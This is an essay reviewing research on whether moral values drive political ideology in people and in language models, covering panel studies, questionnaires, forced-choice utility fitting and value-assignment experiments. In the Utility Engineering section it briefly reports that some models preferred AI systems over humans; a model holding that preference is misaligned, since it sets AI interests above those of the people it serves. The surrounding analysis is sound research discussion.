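Political scientists became interested in values for a different reason. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse asked how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, a property he called constraint. Opinions on different domestic issues had an average correlation of about 0.5 among candidates for the US Congress and about 0.2 among ordinary Americans. When people answered the same questions two years apart, about 13 out of 20 took the same side both times on a typical issue, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on many of the issues and answered more or less at random.

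Some of that randomness came from the questions. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) averaged people's answers to many questions on the same subject, which cancels out much of the error in any single answer. Opinions then looked far more stable. Even if people's opinions are stable, that doesn't explain why one person's opinions go together. Values are an obvious possible explanation.

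Stanley Feldman argued in *Structure and Consistency in Public Opinion* (1988) that people who don't think in terms of left and right may still reason from a few core beliefs. In American survey data, belief in equality of opportunity and in economic individualism, the idea that hard work brings success, helped predict people's policy positions and opinions of candidates.

In *Basic Personal Values, Core Political Values, and Voting*, Schwartz, Caprara and Vecchione (2010) surveyed Italian adults before the 2006 national election and asked many of them afterwards how they had voted. Basic values such as security and concern for all people predicted more specific political values such as law and order or equality, and the political values accounted for the link between basic values and the vote. They interpreted this as basic values shaping political values, which in turn shape voting. However,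 they measured both kinds of values in the same survey, so they relied on theory to put basic values first. The correlations would be much the same if people joined a party first and then learned to describe themselves as its supporters do.

Later work on moral foundations and elections has the same limit. *Moral Values and Voting* tests whether voters choose candidates whose moral values are close to their own, and describes its evidence as correlational.

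### Following the same people over time

If moral foundations cause ideology, they should be fairly stable, and changes in them should lead to changes in politics. *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (Smith, Alford and colleagues, 2017) tested both predictions. In one sample, Australian twins answered questions about the foundations around 2008 and again around 2010. Individual scores changed substantially, and these changes explained little of the change in political attitudes. The twin data also provided little evidence that the foundations are heritable, although moral foundations theory treats them as partly innate.

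Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal. In *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably* (2016), he objected that the first survey measured each foundation with only two questions but ideology with 23. In data from 28,596 people, he found that those two-question scales had an average alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the full six-question scales, and that their average correlation with ideology was 0.29 instead of 0.45. He compares the study to judging whether two mountains have changed, using two drawings by an eight-year-old for one and two photographs for the other, which would make the first mountain seem much less stable whether or not it was.

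*Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) directly tested the causal order between moral values and ideology, using three datasets from two countries. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, the samples were more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, over 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited online. All of them answered questions about morals and politics more than once.

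The usual method for such data is the cross-lagged panel. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be a person's moral scores in the first and second surveys, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ their political scores. The researcher estimates two equations:

$$M_2 = aM_1 + bP_1 + e$$

$$P_2 = cP_1 + dM_1 + u$$

The coefficients $a$ and $c$ measure how stable morals and politics are, and $e$ and $u$ are the variation the equations don't explain. The coefficients of interest are $b$ and $d$. If $b$ is above zero, earlier politics helps predict later morals even after controlling for earlier morals. If $d$ is above zero, earlier morals help predict later politics even after controlling for earlier politics. Based on moral foundations theory, we would expect $d$ to be clearly above zero.

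Hatemi and colleagues found the reverse. Ideology predicted later moral scores two or three times better than moral scores predicted later ideology, and political attitudes were also more stable than moral scores. In their summary, they claim only "some evidence" that politics is the better predictor. Hatemi also told Penn State that prediction does not prove causation.

### What a cross-lagged panel can show

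A cross-lagged panel improves on a single survey because it uses the order of events. It still can't rule out that something else drives both variables, and it handles measurement error badly.

A made-up example shows how error alone can produce the pattern that Hatemi and colleagues reported. Suppose nobody's morals or politics change between the two surveys, and the true correlation between them is 0.6. The surveys measure politics perfectly, but moral scores have a reliability of 0.53, like the two-question scales. The observed correlation between morals and politics is then $\sqrt{0.53} \times 0.6 = 0.437$, and for standardised scores the equations give

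$$b = \frac{0.437\,(1-0.53)}{1-0.437^2} \approx 0.25, \qquad d = 0$$

Neither politics nor morals has changed or affected the other, yet politics appears to shape morals, and morals appear to have no effect on politics. This happens because a poor measure misses part of each person's moral outlook, and their politics supplies some of the missing information. The full six-question scales, with a reliability of 0.74, would reduce $b$ only to 0.18. Better questionnaires reduce the problem but don't remove it as long as politics is easier to measure.

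Hatemi and colleagues considered this objection and report no support for the idea that faulty measurement explained the earlier results. Khazan's Atlantic article, *What Your Politics Do to Your Morals*, gives both sides' later comments. Haidt still thought the Australian measure was invalid, and suggested that events such as Donald Trump's election could have changed people's politics in the other samples without changing their moral scores. Hatemi replied that the Australian questions were the recommended ones at the time, and that his team had tested whether the different versions of the questionnaire performed similarly.

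The method may also give biased estimates because it ignores stable differences between people, as Lucas (2023) argues in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*. For example, a religious upbringing might keep someone both conservative and concerned with purity for life, and the method could show this as an effect of politics on morals. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports that the method found apparent effects between almost all randomly chosen pairs of correlated variables from a large long-term survey. An apparent effect between ideology and morals is therefore weak evidence that one causes the other.

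Lucas favours models that separate each person's long-run average from their temporary departures from it. Such a model would test whether people who have become unusually conservative by their own standards later care more about authority than they usually do. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* opposes making this the standard approach. Either way, the approach would be a poor test of moral foundations theory. If intuitions formed in childhood steer people towards a party by the age of 25, the effect is part of their long-run average, and a study of departures from that average will miss it.

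Haidt makes a related point in his review. He wouldn't expect someone who became a little more compassionate after travelling in a poor country to change party, because ideology is also a social identity and people don't give it up easily. This makes the theory consistent with the panel results. But if identity keeps a person's positions fixed while their values shift, the positions don't simply follow from the values.

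### Party, needs and interests

Evidence that party shapes values also comes from a study that did not use moral foundations questionnaires. Paul Goren's *Party Identification and Core Political Values* (2005) used interviews with the same Americans in 1992, 1994 and 1996 to study belief in equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values and moral tolerance. Party identification was more stable than any of these values, and it influenced all of them over time except traditional family values. None of the four influenced party identification. Goren's statistical model allowed for measurement error, so Haidt's objection has less force here, though unmeasured causes remain possible.

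Experiments give firmer evidence about the direction of causation, because the researcher decides what changes. In the experiments in *Party over policy*, a party's endorsement changed the moral connotations that people saw in a welfare policy. *Reconsidering the link between self-reported personality traits and political preferences* (2021) includes survey experiments in which a subtle reminder of politics brought people's descriptions of their own personality closer to their political preferences. These results concern self-descriptions and judgements about particular policies, so they don't show that party creates a person's deepest moral reactions. But answers to a values questionnaire are also self-descriptions, so politics may affect them too.

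Morals and politics may also share a cause. Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, trace both to psychological needs. Among 225 students, those with a stronger need for definite answers scored higher on the binding foundations (correlation 0.35), and those with more empathy scored higher on care and fairness (correlation 0.38). Van Leeuwen and colleagues propose instead that both reflect the kinds of cooperation that benefit a person. Someone who expects to gain from sharing resources would value fairness and also support redistributive taxes. Their own surveys did not support most of the specific predictions they tested, largely because of poor measurement. Only the link between deference and conservatism held consistently.

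The claim that values produce ideology is therefore unproven, and in its simple form it is probably wrong. Party influences the values that adults profess. It is still unknown whether moral intuitions first lead people to a party, because the participants in these panels were already adults with political attachments when the panels began.

### How little demographics predict

Demographic traits are also a weak explanation of how people vote. In *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, Seo-young Silvia Kim and Jan Zilinsky used machine-learning models to predict Americans' votes for president from five traits: age, gender, race, education and income. The models picked the right one of the two main candidates only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Demographics had not become much more predictive over the decades, despite talk of a country divided along demographic lines.

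Groups can differ widely in their politics even when group membership is a poor predictor of how an individual votes. If 60% of rural voters and 40% of urban voters support the same party, the gap is 20 points, but someone who guessed every vote from place of residence would still be wrong 40% of the time. Race is a partial exception, since Black Americans vote heavily for one party. For most other traits, a prediction about one person should stay close to even odds, and a model that is nearly certain of someone's politics based on one such trait is overconfident.

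Party identification predicts votes far better, since about nine in ten American partisans vote for their own party's candidate. But identifying with a party is already partly a political position.

### What carries over to a language model

A language model does not need the causal step. Training on text teaches it which statements tend to go together, and it can use the association in either direction. In terms of probability, if $m$ is a moral outlook and $p$ a political position, then

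$$P(m,p)=P(m)\,P(p \mid m)=P(p)\,P(m \mid p)$$

The probability that a moral value and a political position occur together in the text equals the probability of the value times the probability of the position given the value. It also equals the probability of the position times the probability of the value given the position. The first product fits people choosing positions to suit their morals, and the second fits people choosing morals to suit their positions. If both processes would produce the same text, a model trained on that text alone can't be used to determine which one did. In either case, the model can learn to infer a position from a stated value and a value from a stated position.

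So a model could derive political positions from values even if hardly anyone does, and it might do so more consistently than people. Writers usually present their values as the reasons for their positions, even when they chose the position first and found the reasons later. Such arguments may make politics look more principled than it is, and a model trained on them could learn the principled version. Its opinions would then resemble those of Converse's congressional candidates, which were more consistent than those of his ordinary voters.

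It's equally possible that a model takes its positions from party labels, which are common in text, and cites values only when they fit those positions, as in the invented example of the model and the housing subsidy. Proof that moral intuitions cause ideology in people would not rule this out.

The human evidence therefore weakens the value explanation in only one respect, which is that researchers can't assume by analogy with people that values drive a model's politics. But they can run an experiment on a model that would be impossible with a voter. They can assign the model a value, ask it about taxes or abortion, and then start again from exactly the same state with the opposite value.

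## Whether an assistant's own political answers follow from a consistent set of values

Researchers can only look for signs of values in the answers the default assistant already gives, because it has no assigned value that an experimenter could swap for another. If it applies a consistent set of values, its answers should agree across wordings and tasks, and its choices between competing goods should fit a single ranking. Values inferred from its answers on some issues should also predict its positions on others.

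### Why consistent answers are not enough

Ranking is the easiest of these requirements to test. Suppose a model chooses between clean air and lower taxes, then between lower taxes and safer streets, then between safer streets and clean air. Its answers can combine in eight ways, two of which are circular, meaning that each option beats one rival and loses to the other. A model with a firm ranking would never give circular answers, while a model that chose at random would give them for a quarter of such triples.

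But a model could pass this test knowing only how left-wing each policy sounds. If it always picks the more left-wing policy, it will never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its choices will also agree across wordings and be predictable on any new issue with a recognisable left-wing side.

Issues on which a value and the usual party line conflict, like the invented housing subsidy, are a better test. A real example is the US federal limit on how much state and local tax people can deduct from their taxable income. Many Democrats from high-tax states want to raise the limit, though most of the savings would go to people with high incomes. An assistant that puts equality first should oppose the change, while one that follows the Democratic line should support it. Some Democrats also oppose the change, however, so the party line is less clear than it is on abortion.

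Because such conflicts are uncommon, overall consistency can be misleading. Suppose equality and the party line lead to the same answer on 90 issues out of 100. A model that only follows the party then gives the egalitarian answer 90% of the time. A researcher could conclude that it values equality, even though it never gives the egalitarian answer on the other ten issues.

### Fitting a scale to forced choices

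*Utility Engineering* (2025) is the best-known attempt to find a value system in models' choices. It presents models with pairs of outcomes and tests whether a single utility function, which gives every outcome a score, can account for what they choose. A common method for such data, which *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also uses, comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome $x$ as varying around an average $\mu_x$ with a spread of $\sigma_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

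$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. No set of scores fits well if many of the choices go in circles.

A utility function fitted the models' choices in *Utility Engineering* well, and the fit improved as models became larger. The paper concludes that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some preferences, such as valuing AI systems above humans, had little to do with left and right, so a political label can't explain all of the order in the choices. It could still explain the political choices, because a model that ranked policies by how left-wing they sound would also fit a utility function. A good fit shows that the choices have an order, but not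 what standard the model used to rank them.

In the same work, changing a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly reduced its political bias. This intervention could be stronger evidence than a fit. The result would suggest that broader preferences shape political positions if the assembly's preferences left out the issues used to measure that bias. Otherwise, the training may simply have taught the model new political answers.

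If a model's answers come from a single value system, its preferences should also stay similar when the task changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* collected more than 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models in five contexts, such as writing a news article or a video script, and the models' preferences changed substantially with the context. This is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, since a model's choices can be consistent within each context and still differ between contexts. It counts against one fixed set of values behind all the answers, but less strongly than it may seem, because a person with firm values might also choose different material for a news article and a video.

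The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* tests newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, with forced choices. Each model chooses thousands of times between prominent people, companies or countries, and the centre combines these choices into a ranking. These rankings are weaker evidence about values than rankings of outcomes are. A model might favour a politician because of her egalitarian policies, because of her party, or because most of the text about her is flattering.

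### Ranking 140 moral statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, from highest to lowest priority. The top column held only eight statements, so participants couldn't give everything top priority. Each model did the task 20 times, ten at each of two temperature settings, which control how random its answers are.

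Two Qwen models from Alibaba gave the same ranking every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly did. The average correlation between GPT-5.1's rankings was only about 0.47, even at the lower temperature. A model could repeat its ranking perfectly by sorting the statements alphabetically, so perfect repetition doesn't prove that a model has values.

Rewording the prompt changed GPT-5.1's rankings more than chance did. Its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher one. If the model had a stable order of priorities, these correlations should have been at least as high as the 0.47 between single runs. However, the team tested only one model this way, with three runs per wording.

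The team also compared the models with 35 people, whose rankings fell into three viewpoints that the researchers labelled empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They matched each model's average ranking at each temperature to the viewpoint it most resembled. The median correlation with the closest viewpoint was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities were unlike any of the three. The models could still have consistent values of their own, and 35 people are a small sample of human outlooks.

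A more elaborate comparison also found little resemblance, but its method is less convincing. It maps how the moral statements relate to one another, using differences between people's viewpoints for the human map but differences between a model's own repeated rankings for the model's map. Those differences in a model's rankings may be mostly random. The method couldn't produce a map for the two Qwen models because their rankings never changed, so a model with perfectly firm priorities would get no score.

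### Stable scores under fixed conditions

The strongest evidence of stability comes from political questionnaires. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8 Values online tests, ten times each. Differences between models accounted for 90–96% of the variation in scores on the five axes they report figures for, and differences between repeated runs accounted for the rest. Nearly all the models were in the libertarian left of the Political Compass.

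All ten runs of a questionnaire used the same prompt, so this result doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. Barmettler cites a figure of under 2% for phrasing from the same team, but that figure can't come from this design.

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. If a model applies a value to the content of an issue, it should apply the same value when the question is translated. But a change of language could lead the model to imitate different speakers, as the character explanation predicts. Some of the difference may also come from imperfect translation, because words such as "freedom" have different associations in different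 languages.

Sakhawat and colleagues also compared results across the questionnaires. The economic axes of the Political Compass and SapplyValues had a correlation of 0.55, so one accounted for about 30% of the variation in the other. The social axis of the Political Compass was almost unrelated to the SapplyValues scale for state authority (0.05) but closely related to the scale for cultural progressivism (−0.64). A model's "libertarian" score may therefore reflect its views on topics such as sex and religion more than a general opposition to authority. These correlations are uncertain because most of the models had similar politics, which makes it hard for any two tests to rank them in the same order.

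### Consistent with a party or with a value

Aldahoul and colleagues measured consistency by counting each survey answer as +1 if it was conservative and −1 if it was liberal, then calculating the variance. If $q$ is the share of conservative answers, the variance is

$$1-(2q-1)^2=4q(1-q)$$

The variance is 0 when every answer is on the same side and 1 when the answers split evenly. For votes on bills and court cases, the study counted how often people voted with their own party or bloc, and how often models sided with Republicans rather than Democrats. The percentages in the table are the splits implied by the variances.

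| Questions | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Median voter 0.79 (73–27%); strong partisans 0.61 (81–19%) | 0.60 (82–18%) |
| Bills in Congress | Legislators 0.19 (95–5%) | 0.66 (79–21%) |
| Supreme Court cases | Justices 0.30 (92–8%) | 0.99 (55–45%) |

On survey questions, models were as consistent as strong partisans. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models' votes on both bills and court cases as close to an even split, but the variance of 0.66 on bills implies a split closer to four to one, so only the court cases look close to random. The researchers suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If so, the models were most consistent where the political label was easiest to recognise, as a model that follows labels would be. A model that applies values might also be inconsistent on court cases, because a short description may not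 reveal who gains or loses from a ruling.

This measure can't separate the two explanations because it treats agreement with one party as consistency. Someone who always puts individual liberty first may agree with the left on abortion and the right on guns, and would therefore score as inconsistent. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. One could invent a value that fits these answers, such as protecting people from harm by funding both hospitals and police, but it would explain them only if it also predicted the model's position on another issue.

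The survey results also seem to apply to the default assistant. When the team removed the instruction to play a voter, the models' answers agreed with their earlier ones at about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This figure covers the 33 of 43 models that took a position on at least half of the questions under every wording. Several models refused to take sides when instructed to answer "as an LLM".

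### From questionnaires to behaviour

If a questionnaire measures a model's values, its scores should predict what the model does elsewhere. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this with 17 models and questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations. They paired each questionnaire with a practical task:

- writing reference letters for men and women
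- recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters
- giving advice on everyday moral dilemmas

The questionnaire scores were related to one another much as they are in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores did not predict behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to show more bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women emphasized warmth and generosity. For the moral foundations, the relationship between scores and behaviour was weak at best.

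Jung and colleagues suggest that models are trained to be cautious when asked blunt questions about women, and that a request for a reference letter does not trigger this caution. A model may also have learned which questionnaire answers go together in people without basing its actions on any of them. In either case, agreement between questionnaires is weak evidence that values direct a model's behaviour. The study did not test political leaning, though, and it used only one task for each trait. A more basic problem is that questionnaire answers could depend on the order of the options. When the team reversed the order, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

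Sakhawat and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked their 26 models to rate the political slant of about 1,000 news articles. A model's economic position on the questionnaires did not predict its errors on economic news (correlation 0.065). This is weaker evidence against underlying values than Jung's, because judging an article's slant is different from taking a position. For example, an egalitarian can recognise an egalitarian article as left-wing.

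For a more direct comparison using real conversations, Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three other models classified the replies as liberal, conservative or neutral. Depending on the model, 64–80% of the replies were neutral, but liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for all five, so the liberal lean on the survey also appeared in ordinary use. An explanation based on values would require the two to agree on individual issues, however, and the researchers say they agreed only in overall direction. The classifications were also rough, since the three judging models often disagreed.

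### The moral profile of a liberal

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares the moral ratings of 21 models with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models rated, from 0 to 4, how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes. Each scene showed a breach of one moral foundation or, in some cases, only of a social norm. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

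The models judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the average American, and breaches of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. Human liberals in Graham and colleagues' research leaned in the same direction. GPT-3 and PaLM gave conservative-leaning answers, but they are older models and answered a different questionnaire. Kirgis found that, within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the average American.

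The profile fits human liberals less well in its details. Kirgis did not split the human sample by party, so the comparison shows that models differ from the average American in a liberal direction, but not how closely they match liberals. Moral foundations theory also groups care with fairness, but models that were harsher about care were not reliably harsher about fairness. They did tend to be harsher about purity and authority. Kirgis thinks this is probably because every developer tries to prevent toxic output.

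The largest gap was on loyalty, and it may have little to do with politics. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train into their models. For example, an employee who jokes about his company's bad year is disloyal but truthful. If this is the reason, the model's low loyalty score comes from a high regard for honesty, which neither party claims.

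Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, address the missing party split by comparing models' moral foundation answers directly with existing research on people. They also examine the models' default answers separately from those given when representing an ideology or playing a demographic persona. But even a perfect match between default assistants and human liberals would not show that values cause the political positions, because a model that imitated a typical liberal would give both liberal moral judgements and liberal opinions.

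Differences between models are more informative, because if values shape positions, the models with the most liberal moral profiles should also have the most liberal politics. In Kirgis's study, the moral profiles of xAI's models were among the closest to the average American's. Aldahoul and colleagues found that xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average, which fits the value explanation. Meta's models were also relatively close to the average American in Kirgis's study, but Aldahoul's team chose one of them, Llama 4 Scout, as an example of a liberal-leaning model on immigration. A proper test would measure both moral profiles and political positions in the same large set of models.

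### Training text

An assistant's politics must come from its training, either from the text of the first stage or from what developers do afterwards.

According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 models in June 2026. One of the statements was that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The survey's "cultural map" places countries on two axes, one from concern with economic and physical security to tolerance and self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values.

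Every model except Talkie was in the more tolerant half of the map, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash were beyond even Sweden. Talkie, trained on text published before 1931, gave more conservative and less secular answers. The news agency Mediafax concludes that different training texts can substantially change a model's answers.

That is probably right, but Talkie is a single model, and its training may differ from that of the other 24 in more than the date of the text. Older writers also had different values, belonged to different social groups and wrote about different kinds of people, so Talkie's answers can't show which of these a model learns. Il Post adds that Talkie was still less traditional than countries in Latin America and Africa today. This may be because the people who published books and newspapers before 1931 were not a cross-section of the population.

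### Later training

Aldahoul and colleagues used surveys from 2022 and 2024 to compare three base models with the assistants built from them. On the 2022 survey, where negative scores are left of centre, the base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 were near the political centre, and Llama 3.1 70B was already somewhat to the left at −1.7. Assistant training moved Qwen left by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0. All three assistants scored close to −2.75, compared with an average of about −3.1 for strong Democrats.

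The same training also made the models' political answers more consistent. The base models mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median voter, while the assistants were about as consistent as strong partisans. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the later training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it.

Part of this change could come from poor measurement of the base models, because random answers produce both a centrist score and an even mix of positions. The team excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever option came first. For the other three, more than 85% of the most common answers stayed the same when the order of the options changed, so random answering is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

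The shift doesn't show that the raters or developers taught the models political opinions. Sakhawat and colleagues think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness rewards empathy and inclusiveness, and so produces what they call a "Silicon Valley Subject". This would fit equally well with the value explanation, in which a trained concern for others extends to healthcare and welfare, and the character explanation, in which training selects a courteous, left-leaning professional.

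Sakhawat and colleagues support this idea by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open ones that anyone can download. On the SapplyValues scale for cultural progressivism, closed models averaged 4.54 and open ones 2.58. The team attributes the gap to closed models' more extensive safety training. But 7 of the 13 closed models are OpenAI's, so the gap may partly reflect one company's practices. Closed models also tend to be larger, and Kirgis found that larger models moved further from the average American in the same direction.

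### Developers' choices

*Large Language Models Reflect* (2024) compares how models from different countries describe political figures. American models differed in how much they reflected progressive values, and Chinese models divided into internationally focused and domestically focused ones. The study concludes that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview. This is a correlation, and a company's models also share training text, human raters and rules about sensitive topics.

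Rules about particular topics can change a model's political answers without changing its values. Mediafax reports that some Chinese models avoid or limit their answers on Taiwanese independence and Tiananmen Square. Many Chinese models still give answers usually called progressive on same-sex marriage and gun control. If their developers had trained them to hold a different set of general values, their answers should have differed on more issues.

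Grok is the clearest case of a model's behaviour matching its developer's stated intention. In the Chalmers University of Technology announcement of the Swedish study, Bruinsma says that most companies seem to aim for neutral, inoffensive text, whereas Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views. Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. This is good evidence that developers can influence a model's leaning, but xAI could have done so by giving Grok general values or by training it on those particular issues.

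Anthropic tries to train values into its Claude models using a constitution, which explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. It published a new version in January 2026. The company also wants Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions, which makes Claude's values harder to measure. A model with strong egalitarian values and a habit of giving both sides would answer a question about taxes in much the same way as a model with no values. Claude's many two-sided answers in the Washington Post test are therefore poor evidence about its values.

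The constitution records what Anthropic intended, but it can't show that the training worked or that any political position follows from it. It does let experimenters avoid inferring a model's values from the same answers they want to explain. They could choose a value from the document and work out what it implies on issues where it conflicts with the usual party line before asking Claude for its position.

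## What changes when a model is told to hold a moral value

Researchers can assign a moral value to a model instead of inferring one from its answers. Yuan and colleagues did this with 12 models and seven moral values. They gave each model a set of moral commitments, had it take the Political Compass Test, and then repeated the test with the commitments reversed. The answers shifted substantially, mostly in the directions expected from research on people, but the cause of the shift is less clear.

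### How the experiment assigned a value

Five of the values were the moral foundations. The other two were utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and deontology, the view that what is right depends on duties and rules.

To assign the model a moral foundation, the team took the six questions about that foundation from the moral foundations questionnaire and filled in the answers. For authority, the team listed statements such as "respect for authority is something all children need to learn", marked them as agreed with, and told the model that these answers described its own moral orientation. To have the model reject authority, the team gave the same statements the opposite answers. For utilitarianism and deontology, the team used six dilemmas each, based on real events. In one, a sailor in an overcrowded lifeboat in 1841 must decide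 whether to throw ten people overboard to improve the others' chances. The model then chose one of the four options for a single political statement and gave a one-sentence reason.

The experiment had five prompt settings:

- No value: the model answers the political statements alone.
- Named value: the prompt tells the model that it strongly endorses or rejects the value, without a questionnaire.
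- First person: the completed questionnaire describes the model's own morality.
- Third person: the questionnaire describes someone else, and the model picks the answer most consistent with that person's morality.
- Campaign: the model plays a political strategist and picks the position most likely to appeal to a voter with that morality.

Nine of the models, from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Microsoft, were open and had at most 14 billion parameters. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and only GPT-5.2 is more recent than 2024. The team turned off random variation in the answers, so the results do not show how much a model's answers would have shifted if the same prompt had been worded differently.

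### Measuring a shift

Let $v_i$ be the position of model $i$ on the compass, with positive numbers for the economic right and for social authoritarianism. The model's shift is its position when endorsing the value minus its position when rejecting it, and the mean shift is the average over all $N$ models:

$$\Delta_i = v_i^{\text{endorse}} - v_i^{\text{reject}}, \qquad \bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

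Directional agreement ignores how far the models moved. It reduces every shift to an arrow of length 1, averages the arrows and measures the length of the result:

$$\rho = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i}{\|\Delta_i\|} \right\|$$

If all the arrows point the same way, $\rho$ is 1, and if they cancel out it is 0. The flip rate is the share of models that end up on opposite sides of zero on a given axis, which happens when the two scores have a negative product:

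$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[v_i^{\text{endorse}}\, v_i^{\text{reject}} < 0\right]$$

The table gives the results for the first-person prompt.

| Value | Mean economic shift | Mean social shift | Average length of shift | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | 7.92 | 0.57 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | 8.62 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 6.16 | 0.63 |
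| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 7.61 | 0.87 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 5.52 | 0.58 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35 | 1.95 | 3.67 | 0.75 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 | 3.07 | 0.36 |

The mean shift for care has a length of $\sqrt{5.76^2 + 3.67^2} = 6.83$, but the models' individual shifts had an average length of 7.92. The mean shift is shorter because the models did not all move in the same direction, and opposite movements cancel out when the shifts are averaged. Most of the disagreement came from models that barely moved. Directional agreement, which counts every model equally, is only 0.57, but weighting each model by the distance it moved raises it to 6.83/7.92, or 0.86.

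Care also changed the economic side of half the models and the social side of a quarter of them.

### What the pattern fits

Models told to value care or fairness moved towards the libertarian left, and those told to value loyalty, authority or purity moved towards the authoritarian end. Graham and colleagues found the same division between liberals and conservatives. A model could produce this pattern by applying the values or by imitating typical liberals and conservatives, so the overall pattern doesn't favour either explanation.

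Purity is more informative, since it moved the models by 4.83 points on the social axis and hardly at all on the economic one. If the models had treated a concern for purity as the sign of an ordinary American conservative, they should also have shifted toward free markets. The team repeated the experiment with Schwartz's ten basic values, and tradition had a similarly lopsided effect (0.71 economic, 3.91 social), while power moved the models strongly on both axes (6.22 and 5.38). These results count against the simplest character explanation, in which any conservative cue makes a model adopt the whole conservative platform. They do not rule out a more specific character, such as a devout traditionalist with mixed views on economics.

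The results for utilitarianism depended on how the prompt conveyed it. Yuan and colleagues connect the shift to the right with utilitarian support for efficient markets and centralised regulation. But endorsing utilitarianism in these dilemmas means approving of torturing a kidnapper and deliberately exposing a gardener's eight-year-old son to smallpox, so the dilemmas may have conveyed harshness more than concern for everyone's well-being.

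The team also replaced the dilemmas with six statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, one of which accepts temporary political oppression for the sake of general happiness. The economic shift fell to 1.05 and the social shift rose to 4.01. Just naming utilitarianism produced smaller shifts in scattered directions, with an agreement of 0.22. The team treats the two questionnaires as confirming each other, since both moved models towards the authoritarian right. But if the models had been applying utilitarianism itself, changing the examples shouldn't have doubled its social effect.

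For deontology, the models moved by about 3 points on average, but in different directions. GPT-4o rated how well the one-sentence reasons rested on the assigned value, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.12 for deontology and 4.36 for care. The dilemmas probably failed to convey deontology at all, so we can learn little from them about its political effect.

The failure serves as a rough benchmark, because it suggests that a model can move about 3 points without a clear value to follow. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues also found, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, that a prompt's phrasing can significantly change a model's score. The shifts for the five foundations were roughly two to three times the 3-point benchmark. They also went in opposite directions for different foundations under the same template, which a general sensitivity to wording would not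 produce.

### When the value belongs to someone else

For most of the seven values, the first-person prompt had a stronger effect when the same questionnaire described a stranger. If the prompt worked by giving the model a value of its own, the effect should have been weaker. The table gives the average length of the shift in each setting.

| Value | Named value | First person | Third person | Campaign |
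|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 9.64 | 7.92 | 8.59 | 10.96 |
| Fairness | 8.87 | 8.62 | 8.65 | 11.65 |
| Loyalty | 8.98 | 6.16 | 7.28 | 9.04 |
| Authority | 9.89 | 7.61 | 8.55 | 10.15 |
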